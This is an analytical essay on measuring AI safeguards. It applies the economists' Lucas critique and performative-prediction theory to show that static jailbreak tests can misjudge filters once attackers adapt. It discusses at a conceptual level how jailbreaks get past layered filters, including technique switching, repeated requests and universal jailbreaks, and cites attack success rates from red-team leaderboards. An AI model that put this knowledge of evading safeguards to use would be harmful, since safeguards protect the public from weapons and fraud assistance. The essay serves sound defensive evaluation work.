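# Measuring AI Safeguards When Attackers Respond to the Measurement

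## Why past attacks can mislead about a new safeguard

AI safeguards are technical measures that keep users from getting a model's help with harmful acts, such as making a weapon, breaking into a computer network or running a fraud. Before a developer releases a model, testers attack its safeguards and report how many attacks succeed. Many of these tests reuse attacks devised against earlier systems. After release, though, people who want harmful help may change their methods in response to the new safeguard, so that their attacks no longer resemble those in the test. Economists met the same problem when forecasting the effects of economic policies. They call it the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976.

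Safeguards usually come in layers. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They add filters, often smaller models, that check what the user sends (input filters) or what the model is about to answer (output filters) and block whatever looks dangerous. They also monitor accounts and ban users who repeatedly try to get harmful answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, and in a layered system it has to get past every layer in its way.

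### What a static test measures

A test starts from a list of harmful requests. The testers put each request to the model, often after rewriting it with a known jailbreak technique, and a judge (a person or another AI model) marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. Write $J_i = 1$ if attack $i$ succeeds and $J_i = 0$ if it fails. Over $n$ attacks,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i .$$

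A test is static when the testers fix the attacks in advance, without regard to the safeguard being tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmarks, which use fixed inputs, from red-teaming, in which people or programs probe a system and react to what it does.

The arithmetic is trivial, but choosing the $n$ attacks is difficult. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is only an estimate of the probability that an attack drawn from a particular population will succeed. The testers have to specify that population by stating which harmful goals it covers, what counts as success, and what resources and information the attackers have. If the population changes, the rate can change a great deal even though the safeguard stays the same.

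One test on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, takes its prompts from past conversations in which people tried to talk a model into harmful answers. An attacker in a live conversation can read a reply and try something else, but the test reuses the old transcripts. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a catalogue entry from a Stanford lab, describes them as a "static item bank" of 995 items, with results for 81 models. It also lists the test as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched up near the top and no longer separate the models much.

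A newer example is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes five evaluations that together reward a model for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, with extra weight on the refusals. The firm runs open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) without any filters, because a motivated user could do the same. Four of the evaluations are public, and the firm developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". But a technique becomes common by working on earlier models, so the adversarial score measures how a new model fares against methods that were already popular when it came out. This is useful to know because many people will try those methods first. Artificial Analysis calls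 this version a starting point and plans to use more sophisticated techniques.

The attacks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are closer to those of live attackers because the company sources them from public red-teaming competitions. On its chemical-weapons test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has an estimated 1.4% chance of breaking within one attempt, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of the training data for new models, but this does not limit what attackers do after the release.

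A good score on a fixed set of attacks does not, by itself, imply anything about how a safeguard will perform after release. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) notes that zero successes in 520 independent attempts put the success rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks drawn from the same mix as the test. If the safeguard fails on one kind of request that the test almost never samples but real users send constantly, it can pass the test and still fail nearly every time in use. To predict performance after release, the tester therefore needs a further assumption about how the test mix relates to the real one. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of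 no large public collection of real attack traffic that would show how much benchmarks differ from actual attacks.

Even a test that perfectly matches traffic on the day it is run can mislead, because the safeguard itself can change the traffic. Lucas's argument is about this effect.

### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s economists were advising governments with large statistical models of the economy. They estimated from past data how consumption, investment, wages and prices moved together. To predict the effect of a new policy, they changed the policy in the model and held the estimated relationships fixed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that such models forecast the next few quarters well, but argued that they could not be used to compare policies at all.

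The famous case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages from 1861 to 1957 had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists soon took the curve to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

Lucas asked why the pattern existed in the first place. In his model, producers see the price of what they sell but cannot see the general price level. If their own price goes up, the cause may be stronger demand for their product, and then it pays to produce more. Or all prices may be rising together, and then it doesn't. Unable to tell, they guess, and partly respond. Output therefore rises above its normal trend only when inflation comes out higher than people expected:

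$$\text{output above trend} = k \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose $k = 0.5$ and everybody expects inflation of 2%, because that has been the average for years. Output is then 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below trend in a year with no inflation. A statistician who has only the data on inflation and output will find that the line output above trend $= 0.5 \times$ inflation $- 1$ fits every year in the sample.

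Now suppose a government tries to exploit the line by holding inflation at 6%. The line predicts output 2% above trend, and for a while the government may get it. But once people come to expect 6%, the term in brackets drops to zero and output returns to trend with inflation still at 6%, so the relationship breaks down because the government used it. In Lucas's model, $k$ also shrinks if the new policy makes the general price level more erratic, because producers learn to attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

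The statistician in this story made no mistake, and a longer data series would not have helped. Lucas's complaint was that the true relationships change when policy changes, not that the relationships had been estimated badly. He also warned against relying on good short-term forecasts for reassurance. The Phillips curves of the day had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way but missed the shift it caused.

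People's response to a policy can also strengthen it. Lucas also analyzed a tax credit for firms that invest, which earlier forecasts had treated as permanent. If firms know that the credit comes and goes, they hurry to invest while it lasts, and under one set of plausible assumptions its effect is about 4.5 times the forecast. So we can't infer from the critique alone whether a forecast will be too high or too low. This matters for safeguards too, because some attackers respond to them by giving up.

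Economists call an estimate reduced-form if it describes an observed relationship without modelling the choices that produce it, as the statistician's line does. They call a parameter structural if they assume it will stay the same when the policy changes, an assumption critics can dispute. In the Phillips curve case, Lucas's candidate for a structural parameter was producers' willingness to shift work from one period to another when prices make it worthwhile, which depends on tastes and technology.

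Ragnar Frisch made the argument before Lucas, in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944 and Jacob Marschak in 1953. Lucas did not claim to be first, and his footnotes credit Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. The argument is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, under which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For AI safeguards, Goodhart's law applies to a developer who trains a model until it passes a known test, while the Lucas critique applies to attackers who change method because the model now blocks the old one. Those attackers would make the forecast wrong even if the developer had never looked at the test.

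### The same argument with a filter

Machine-learning researchers know Lucas's point. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) discusses it as a warning that acting on a model can disrupt the facts the model was built on. However, no established school of thought applies it to AI safeguards, so the parallel has to be judged on its own merits.

Take an invented case. A developer has a log of past attacks on its model, of which 90% use technique A and 10% use technique B. The developer builds a filter that blocks 95% of A and 20% of B. Replaying the log against the filter gives a forecast:

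$$0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.125,$$

or an attack success rate of 12.5%. That looks like a strong filter.

Presumably, 90% of the attacks used A because it was easy and worked on the old system. A rarely works on the new one, so some attackers may switch to B. If half of the people who used A switch, the mix becomes 45% A and 55% B, and the success rate is 46.25%. If all of them switch, it is 80%. In general, if a share $m$ of the A users switch, the success rate is $0.125 + 0.675m$. Replaying the log measures only the case $m = 0$, where nobody switches.

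The developer can also choose the wrong filter. Suppose a second candidate blocks 70% of A and 70% of B.

| Share of A users who switch to B | Attacks using A | Attacks using B | Success rate, first filter | Success rate, second filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Half | 45% | 55% | 46.25% | 30% |
| All | 0% | 100% | 80% | 30% |

The first filter does much better on the old log, but the second is better once more than about 26% of the A users switch. Collecting more past attacks would not reveal this. With 10,000 past attacks, the sampling error on the 12.5% figure is well under one percentage point, while the error from ignoring a switch by half of the A users is almost 34 points.

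In Lucas's terms, the 90/10 mix is reduced-form because it reflects what attackers chose when they faced the old system. The filter's success rate against each technique is more likely to be stable, though it too can change as people get more skilled with B. Attackers' goals, skills and budgets are more fundamental, and a new filter probably won't change them, at least for a while. A forecast of the new mix has to start from those.

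### What attackers can do in response

Moving from A to B is a mild response, because the testers had seen B and could measure the filter against it. Attackers can also invent a technique C that isn't in the log. The test didn't measure the filter against C, so testers can no longer treat 80% as the worst case. Researchers have often designed attacks for a specific published defense and broken it, even though it had done well against older attacks.

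Attackers can also keep their method and put in more effort. The easiest way is to repeat the request. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests selected from 180,000 real conversations. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技, reports that the models complied in about 15% of runs. When Arena counted a request as successful if any of five runs succeeded, the average rose to 28.8%, and the rate for the most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every run had been an independent draw at 15%, five tries would have succeeded about 56% of the time. The much smaller rise suggests that compliance is concentrated in certain requests and that blind repetition gives an attacker only limited help. The test repeated each request unchanged, so it did not cover attackers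 who reword a request after each refusal.

Some attackers will switch to another model. The developer that installed the filter then sees its own numbers improve, while the harm moves to a competitor's product. Criminologists call this displacement, a term that also covers changes of time or method. Attackers do have weaker models to move to. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compared four leading models in July 2026 and reported that two withstood attack and the other two could each be broken for under $300.

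The number of attackers can change along with their methods. Suppose the log in the example held 1,000 attacks, and that after the filter goes live, 600 of the 900 attackers using A give up and the rest carry on as before. That leaves 300 attacks with A, of which 15 succeed, and 100 with B, of which 80 succeed. The success rate is 23.75%, nearly double the forecast. But the safeguard has done better than the static test predicted, because only 95 attacks succeed instead of the 125 that the forecast implied.

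Past attacks can also understate the risk of a looser safeguard, because loosening it can draw in attackers who had stayed away. Economists often illustrate this with Fort Knox, the American gold depository, which nobody has ever robbed but which robbers would target if the guards were removed. Similarly, a lack of attacks under a strict safeguard is weak evidence about how many a looser one would face. Entry also depends on what the model is worth to an attacker. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that skilled groups may find it easier to pursue their aims without AI while models are no more capable than the groups themselves, and may invest heavily in getting past safeguards once a model offers them something new or much cheaper.

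Finally, attackers can change their methods after reading published test results. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority changes the activity it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the later study of such feedback back to him, and borrows from economists of the 1950s a distinction between private predictions, which cannot alter events, and public ones, which can. The same distinction applies to safeguard tests. If the developer in the example keeps its results private, the attackers using A have to discover by trial and error that B works better. If it publishes a breakdown by technique, they can look up that B succeeds four times out of five. But outside researchers need the same breakdown to check the developer's claims.

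### Where the analogy is weaker

Lucas's households and firms were trying to sell goods and plan their spending, and the policy failed as a by-product. Attackers are trying to get past the safeguard, but assuming the worst case, 80% in the example, is still too pessimistic for most of them. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) separates opponents who want a model to fail from opponents who pursue some gain of their own, and treats the second kind as a middle ground between naive optimism and worst-case pessimism. For example, a fraudster who wants money may never learn B if it takes a week to learn and some other fraud takes an afternoon. For such attackers, the right forecast lies somewhere between 12.5% and 80%, and finding it requires knowing what they want and how much time, effort or money each option takes.

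The difference in intent also makes Lucas's remedy unsuitable for AI safeguards. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must announce a clear rule and stick to it, so that economists can estimate the response. A developer who explained its filters that fully would be helping the people it wants to stop. Some secrecy is sensible, but it makes attackers' reactions harder to predict.

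The producers in Lucas's model choose how much of a good to make, and past data cover a fair range of those choices. Attackers can also invent new techniques. No estimate from past behaviour covers a technique that nobody has tried, so a structural model of attackers will have a gap that Lucas's did not. Averages can also be less informative about attackers than about producers. In Lucas's model, individual surprises cancel out across many markets. Credit-card fraud may work like that, but with a biological weapon a single success could matter more than ten thousand failures, and the attacker who succeeds is unlikely to be typical.

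It is harder to predict how soon attackers will adapt. Macroeconomists recognise an exception to the critique, which *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) restates. If a policy change is small enough, the old estimates remain usable for a long time because the public is slow to notice it. This exception helps developers less, because an attacker whose request fails notices at once. But an attacker who notices a refusal may not know how to get round it. Many people who send harmful requests have little skill or commitment, and a filter built from old attacks will stop those who keep using those attacks. How many people do so is an empirical question.

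## A mathematical model of attackers who respond

To forecast how a safeguard will perform after release, a developer has to account for how the mix of attacks depends on the safeguard. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a mathematical framework for such problems. A prediction is performative if using it changes what it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's credit-scoring model leads loan applicants to rearrange their finances. The framework applies to safeguards almost unchanged.

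### The mix of attacks as a function of the safeguard

Let $\theta$ stand for a safeguard's settings, such as how strictly each filter blocks and when the developer bans an account. The distribution map $D(\theta)$ gives the mix of attacks that arises when the developer deploys $\theta$. Let the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ be 1 if attack $z$ gets past the safeguard and 0 if it doesn't. The average loss over a mix $D$,

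$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

is then the attack success rate of $\theta$ on that mix.

If $\theta_0$ is the old safeguard, a static test on past attacks estimates $\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_0))$. The rate after release is $\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split it into two parts:

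$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_0)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_0))\big].$$

The bracketed term is the error from measuring the new safeguard on the old mix, and a bigger test set does not reduce it.

In the example with two techniques, the filter blocked 95% of A and 20% of B, so A succeeded 5% of the time and B 80%. With two techniques, the bracket equals the rise in B's share of attacks multiplied by the gap between the two success rates. If half of the attackers using A switch to B, B's share rises by 45 percentage points, and the overall success rate rises by $0.45 \times 0.75 = 0.3375$, from 12.5% to 46.25%. The static test's error is large only if both factors are large. If a filter blocks A and B equally well, the error is zero no matter how many attackers switch.

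$D(\theta)$ contains only shares, not totals, so it does not account for attackers who give up. We can fix this by counting "no attack" as an option with a loss of zero. In the earlier case, where 600 of 1,000 attackers gave up and 95 attacks succeeded, the risk is then 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%, which is below the forecast of 12.5%.

### Attackers who weigh gains against costs

The framework leaves open where $D(\theta)$ comes from. Strategic classification, an older line of research on people who adapt to automated decisions, fills this gap by assuming that everybody chooses a best response. A person who would otherwise have used $x$ picks the $x'$ that maximizes gain minus cost:

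$$x' = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}} \big[\, u(\tilde{x};\theta) - c(x,\tilde{x}) \,\big].$$

Here $u$ is what the person expects to gain by using $\tilde{x}$ against safeguard $\theta$, and $c$ is the cost of changing from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$. Everyone's choices together give $D(\theta)$, so Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their framework.

In the example, suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an attacker, in any unit of money or effort. Technique B is more trouble than A, and the extra trouble per attack varies among the A users, spread evenly from 0 to 150 in the same unit. Against the 95/20 filter, an attack with A is worth 5 on average and an attack with B is worth 80. Switching therefore gains 75, so the A users whose extra trouble is below 75 switch. That is half of them, and the success rate is 46.25%. That half was an assumption before, but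 now it follows from how much attackers value success and how much trouble each technique takes.

The same reasoning works for other filters. If $g$ is the gap between B's success rate and A's, then a fraction $100g/150$ of the A users switch, and

$$\text{share of attacks using B} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{100g}{150} = 0.1 + 0.6g .$$

This line is the example's distribution map, for any filter that leaves B at least as successful as A.

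Now suppose the developer improves the filter so that it blocks 60% of B and still blocks 95% of A. B then succeeds 40% of the time, and the gap is 0.35. The developer has two logs of past attacks, one from before any filter and one from the time of the 95/20 filter, and can replay either.

| Basis of the forecast | Attacks using A | Attacks using B | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 90% | 10% | 8.5% |
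| Latest log | 45% | 55% | 24.25% |
| Cost model | 69% | 31% | 15.9% |

If the cost model is right, the forecast from the original log is too low because it leaves out everyone who switches. The forecast from the latest log is too high because it includes people who found B worthwhile at an 80% success rate but won't at 40%. In this example, the latest log's forecast is slightly further off.

This result holds only if B takes extra effort on every attack. If the extra effort is needed only once, such as the time it takes to learn B, people who have already learned it will keep using it, since B still works far more often than A. The mix then stays at 45/55, and the latest log gives the correct success rate, 24.25%. The order of releases matters in that case, because if the developer had launched the 95/60 filter first, fewer people would have learned B, and the success rate would have been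 15.9%.

### What repeated retraining achieves

Developers often deal with new attacks by collecting them and updating the safeguard. Perdomo and colleagues model this as repeated risk minimization, in which the developer always picks the settings that work best against the mix that the previous settings produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_t)).$$

They distinguish two things a developer might hope to reach. A safeguard is performatively stable if no other safeguard would do better on the mix of attacks that it attracts itself, so that retraining just returns the same safeguard. It is performatively optimal if no other safeguard has a lower success rate once attackers have responded. In symbols,

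$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{PS})), \qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

The formulas for stability and optimality look alike, but when the developer compares safeguards, the mix stays fixed in the definition of stability and changes with each safeguard in the definition of optimality.

Suppose, in the example, that stricter filters would refuse too many harmless requests, so the blocking rates for A and B can add up to at most 115 points and neither can exceed 95%. The 95/20 filter is already at the 115-point limit, but the developer can shift blocking from A to B. The attackers respond as before.

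| Filter | Blocks A | Blocks B | Mix it attracts (A/B) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the original log | 95% | 20% | 45/55 | 46.25% |
| Stable | 90.8% | 24.2% | 50/50 | 42.5% |
| Optimal | 74.2% | 40.8% | 70/30 | 35.8% |

Under the stable filter, attackers use both techniques equally often, so the developer would gain nothing by blocking more of one and less of the other and has no reason to change the filter. The optimal filter is clearly better, but a developer who retrained would abandon it. In its log, 70% of attacks use A, and by replaying that log the developer would estimate that switching to the 95/20 filter would cut the success rate to 27.5%. Once attackers responded to the switch, the rate would instead rise to 46.25%.

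Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because no other model would do better on the data that a stable model generates. A developer can check for stability by collecting fresh attacks, retraining on them, and seeing whether the new safeguard handles them better than the old one. The developer can't check for optimality this way, because data from one safeguard generally don't show how attackers would respond to another.

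In the example, retraining doesn't find the stable filter. Starting from the original log, the developer picks 95/20. The attackers respond, and the next log has slightly more B than A, so retraining flips the filter to 20/95, with a forecast success rate of 38.75%. But A now succeeds 80% of the time, so everyone who started with A goes back to it, and the actual success rate is at least 72.5%. The log after that is mostly A, and retraining flips the filter back to 95/20.

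### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which this kind of cycling cannot happen. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the mix of attacks can move when the safeguard changes by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one mix into the other. In the example, if $g$ describes the filter, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, because each extra point of gap moves 0.6 points of the attacks from A to B.

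The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much a change in the attacks can alter the slope of the loss, and therefore how much the developer wants to adjust the safeguard. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum amount that the loss curves upward as the settings change. When the loss curves sharply, a small change in the mix of attacks moves the best settings only slightly, but when it doesn't curve at all, $\gamma$ is zero and a small change can move them from one extreme to the other. The example cycles because the success rate is a straight-line function of the blocking rates. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar case with a straight-line loss, in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how small the sensitivity is.

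Curvature can come from other things the developer cares about. Suppose the developer also adds a penalty of $0.5g^2$ for lopsided filters, because pushing one blocking rate to an extreme refuses disproportionately many harmless requests. Then $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and 0.6 is less than 1, so the condition holds. Repeated retraining, starting from the original log, sets the gap at 40 points, then 16, 30 and 22, and the gap settles at 25. If the penalty were half as steep, $\gamma$ would be 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2, and the swings would grow until the filter reached its limits.

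A stable point is also close to the optimum when sensitivity is low and the loss curves sharply. The distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change as an attack changes. With the added cost in the example, the stable gap is 25 points and the optimal gap is 18.

The result applies to adversarial training, a common defense in which developers repeatedly generate attacks against the current model and train on them. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that this is equivalent to a version of repeated retraining that takes one small step per round. This procedure moves toward a stable point, so even if it converges, a safeguard with a lower attack success rate may exist.

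Real attackers could break the condition. For example, if a small change to a filter makes a universal jailbreak possible and someone publishes it, a large share of attackers may adopt it at once. The mix of attacks then jumps, and no finite $\varepsilon$ describes the jump. The loss is also a problem, because an attack either gets through or doesn't, and the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe Mofakhami and colleagues' version of the theorem, which states the conditions in terms of a model's outputs. This version suits neural networks better, but it still requires a limit on how sharply people respond.

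A more basic difficulty is that the theorem treats $D(\theta)$ as fixed. Deploying the same safeguard in January and in June has to produce the same mix of attacks, which rules out attackers who learn in the meantime. It also rules out changes at other companies, though a rival that loosens its safeguards may draw attackers away. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey extensions that relax these assumptions. In one of them the mix depends on every competitor's model. In another, only part of the population responds in each period:

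$$D_t = \lambda D_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,D(\theta).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and monthly periods, the attack success rate against the 95/20 filter would be 12.5% at launch, 29.4% after one month and 37.8% after two, and would eventually approach 46.25%. A developer who measured once, a month after release, would see only half of the eventual rise.

Even where the condition holds, each round of retraining needs a new deployment and a new sample of attacks, which for a live safeguard includes attacks that succeeded. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the method practical only where samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulation.

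### Do people choose best responses?

The cost model assumes that attackers know how well each technique works and always take the best option. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this is a poor description of how people react to automated decisions. (Microfoundations are the assumptions about individuals from which economists derive the behavior of a whole population, a project that Lucas's critique did much to encourage.)

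If everyone responded perfectly to a cutoff, they would either move exactly to it or not move at all, leaving a cluster of people at the cutoff and a gap just short of it. The paper collects cases in which this doesn't happen. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, but the distribution of scores in 2003 looks continuous there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews near the rounding points, yet researchers found no significant jump in the number of restaurants there. New York's school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, because teachers knew the marks and adjusted scores while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading.

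Giving people different costs does not prevent the pile-up, because a person's cost affects whether they move, not where. The two-technique example avoids the pile-up only because switchers have a single place to go. With a filter that gives each request a suspicion score, perfectly informed attackers would all end up just under the blocking threshold.

The assumption also leads to fragile conclusions about retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, for a simple cutoff rule, that stable points exist if everybody responds perfectly, and also if nobody responds. But if some people respond perfectly and others never do, the stable points vanish, however few the non-responders are, and retraining oscillates. This happens because the people who respond move from just below the cutoff up to it, leaving only non-responders behind. The decision maker can classify those people better by lowering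 the cutoff. Once it does, the others adjust to the new cutoff, and retraining raises it again.

Their alternative is noisy response, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This smooths out the jumps, so stable points still exist when some people never respond. The best cutoff is also less extreme than the one a decision maker would choose when expecting perfect responses.

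These objections change the forecast little when attackers make random mistakes, but much more when they all make the same one. Suppose the A users misjudge the gain of 75 by up to 50, too high as often as too low. Because their costs are evenly spread, the errors cancel, half of them still switch, and the success rate stays at 46.25%. If a fifth of the A users never reconsider their method, the rate falls to 39.5%. If all the A users believe that B works 40% of the time when it really works 80%, only 23% switch and the rate falls to 28.25%. That mistake may not last, since one attacker who tries B can tell the others.

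Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, also assume that people roughly choose best responses, but ask what those responses accomplish. They call a response gaming if it changes the classifier's decision without changing the quality the classifier is supposed to detect, and improvement if it raises that quality. Their example is a software company that favors job applicants with many open-source contributions. Applicants who contribute more in response are improving if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely happen to contribute more.

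An attacker who rewords a request to look harmless is gaming the safeguard's filter, while one who settles for less dangerous information has reduced the harm. Either way, the log contains fewer requests that look dangerous. Miller and colleagues prove that any reliable method for designing classifiers that bring about improvement could also be used to work out which variables cause which, and observational data generally cannot settle that. They prove the same for a kind of cost function that earlier work took for granted, under which raising one's true quality takes more effort than appearing to. The features a classifier uses are also not enough to determine whether it brings about improvement. In one of their examples, a classifier that uses only a superficial feature still does so, because changing that feature alone is harder than changing it together with the real one.

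The problem is still solvable, as Miller and colleagues say, because experiments can reveal causes that logs can't. A developer therefore needs to base the cost model on evidence about what happens when incentives change.

### Estimating the response from data

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran such an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much as digital lenders there do to decide who gets credit. They then paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, for example to make more calls in a week. They measured how hard each habit was to manipulate by how much a payment changed it. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple measures such as average call length were easier to change than complicated ones such as the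 variation in call length.

The researchers used these costs to build decision rules that gave less weight to habits people could easily fake. To test the rules, they offered participants money if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. When participants learned how the rule worked, standard machine-learning rules performed 23% worse on average, compared with about 8% worse for the rules that allowed for manipulation. In simulations, periodic retraining converged slowly or not at all.

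This is good evidence that researchers can measure how hard it is to respond and that knowing this helps. It also supports modeling responses as noisy. As Jagadeesan and colleagues note, participants who saw the rule tended to change their habits in the right direction but by widely varying amounts, and those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. However, the rewards were small, and participants chose from a fixed list of phone habits, whereas an attacker can invent a new technique.

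Often a developer can't run an experiment and has only data from before and after a release. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate costs from such data. The method assumes that the benefit people seek is known, and estimates the costs that would make the shift from the old distribution to the new one a best response. It matches the two distributions using optimal transport, a technique for finding the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another, so it doesn't require following individuals over time.

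They also show that data from a few releases cannot determine the cost function, because infinitely many cost functions are consistent with the moves people made in response to those releases. The two-technique example has the same problem. After the 95/20 filter, the developer sees that half of the A users switched for a gain of 75, and wants to know how many would switch for a gain of 35 under the 95/60 filter. Three assumptions about costs fit the observation equally well.

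| Costs of the A users | Would switch for a gain of 35 | Success rate, 95/60 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 50 to 100 | None | 8.5% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 150 | 23% | 15.9% |
| Zero for half, above 75 for the rest | 50% | 24.25% |

The earlier forecasts from the two logs are the ends of this range. More data from the same release would not narrow the range, but a release with a different gap would. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. If the learner knows the parameters of the distribution map only to within some interval, the guarantee on its performance contains an error term proportional to that uncertainty, which more data from the old distribution cannot remove.

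Bracale and colleagues get around the problem by assuming that the cost belongs to a particular mathematical family, which includes the squared distance used in many earlier papers. They show that a model with the wrong costs can do arbitrarily badly, and even worse than one that makes the same prediction for everybody. Their own method did well on a real credit dataset to which they added simulated responses, and errors in the assumed benefit had little effect on its predictions of how people would respond. But those predictions got worse the more the new model differed from the one that had produced the data. This is a weakness for safeguards, because a developer most needs a forecast when it is about to make large changes.

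An imperfect cost model may be better than none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Lin and Zrnic, who split the error of such a model into a statistical part, which shrinks as data accumulate, and a part that comes from assuming the wrong form, which doesn't. Methods that assume no particular form avoid the second part, but they learn so slowly that a roughly correct model can beat them when data are scarce, as they are for a developer that has released only a handful of safeguards.

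Nearly all the experiments in this field, like the credit test, use real people's data but simulate their reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and observing what followed. Such a record would cover only the models deployed, and collecting it could be very expensive or unethical. A developer that wanted such a record for its safeguards would have to release some weak safeguards on purpose and watch people get past them.

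## How much attackers change in practice

In the example with two techniques, the filter that looked best on the old log remains the better choice if no more than about 26% of the attackers using A switch to B. The objection to historical estimates therefore depends on how many attackers switch. If few do, a developer can keep choosing filters by replaying old attacks. Economists have argued for decades about how strongly people respond to a change of policy, and researchers have measured the response of hijackers, car thieves and card fraudsters. There is much less evidence about people who attack AI systems.

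### Did the old economic relationships break?

Lucas argued mainly from theory. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the support offered for his critique in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his paper. They found virtually no empirical evidence for it, and numerous studies that seemed to refute it for particular relationships. As an illustration, they tested the demand for money in Britain for "super exogeneity". The test takes a known change in the conditions people faced, such as a change in policy, and checks whether the relationship between those conditions and people's behavior changed too. If it didn't, the effect Lucas described isn't detectable in that case.

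Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, used American data from 1966 to 1997 to compare a backward-looking model, the kind Lucas criticized, with forward-looking models, the kind he recommended. The backward-looking model predicts inflation and output from their own recent past and from interest rates. The forward-looking models start from households and firms that plan ahead and form expectations about policy. Monetary policy clearly changed during this period. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, began setting interest rates differently, and an equation fitted to its earlier behavior misses the later rates by more than twice as much as the earlier ones.

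Estrella and Fuhrer found no statistically significant change in the backward-looking model's coefficients at any of the known changes in policy. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the coefficients had stayed the same, was never below 0.19 for this model. It was always below 0.05 for the forward-looking models, and practically zero for the simplest of them. When the researchers fitted the backward-looking model to data from before the 1979 change, its one-quarter-ahead predictions for the following 18 years still had a correlation of more than 0.9 with actual inflation and output.

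This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace attack logs with a model of attackers' motives. Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a structural model can break down because it misdescribes what people want, what constrains them or how they form expectations. A developer with the wrong theory of attackers could do worse than one who replays last month's log. Still, the forward-looking models in this comparison fitted the data badly even before 1979, so the result counts against those models more than against structural modeling in general. The backward-looking model wasn't entirely stable either, since the researchers found a break in 1983 when they searched across all dates, with a p-value of about 0.02. They also warned that a model that was stable under past policy changes may not be stable under untried ones.

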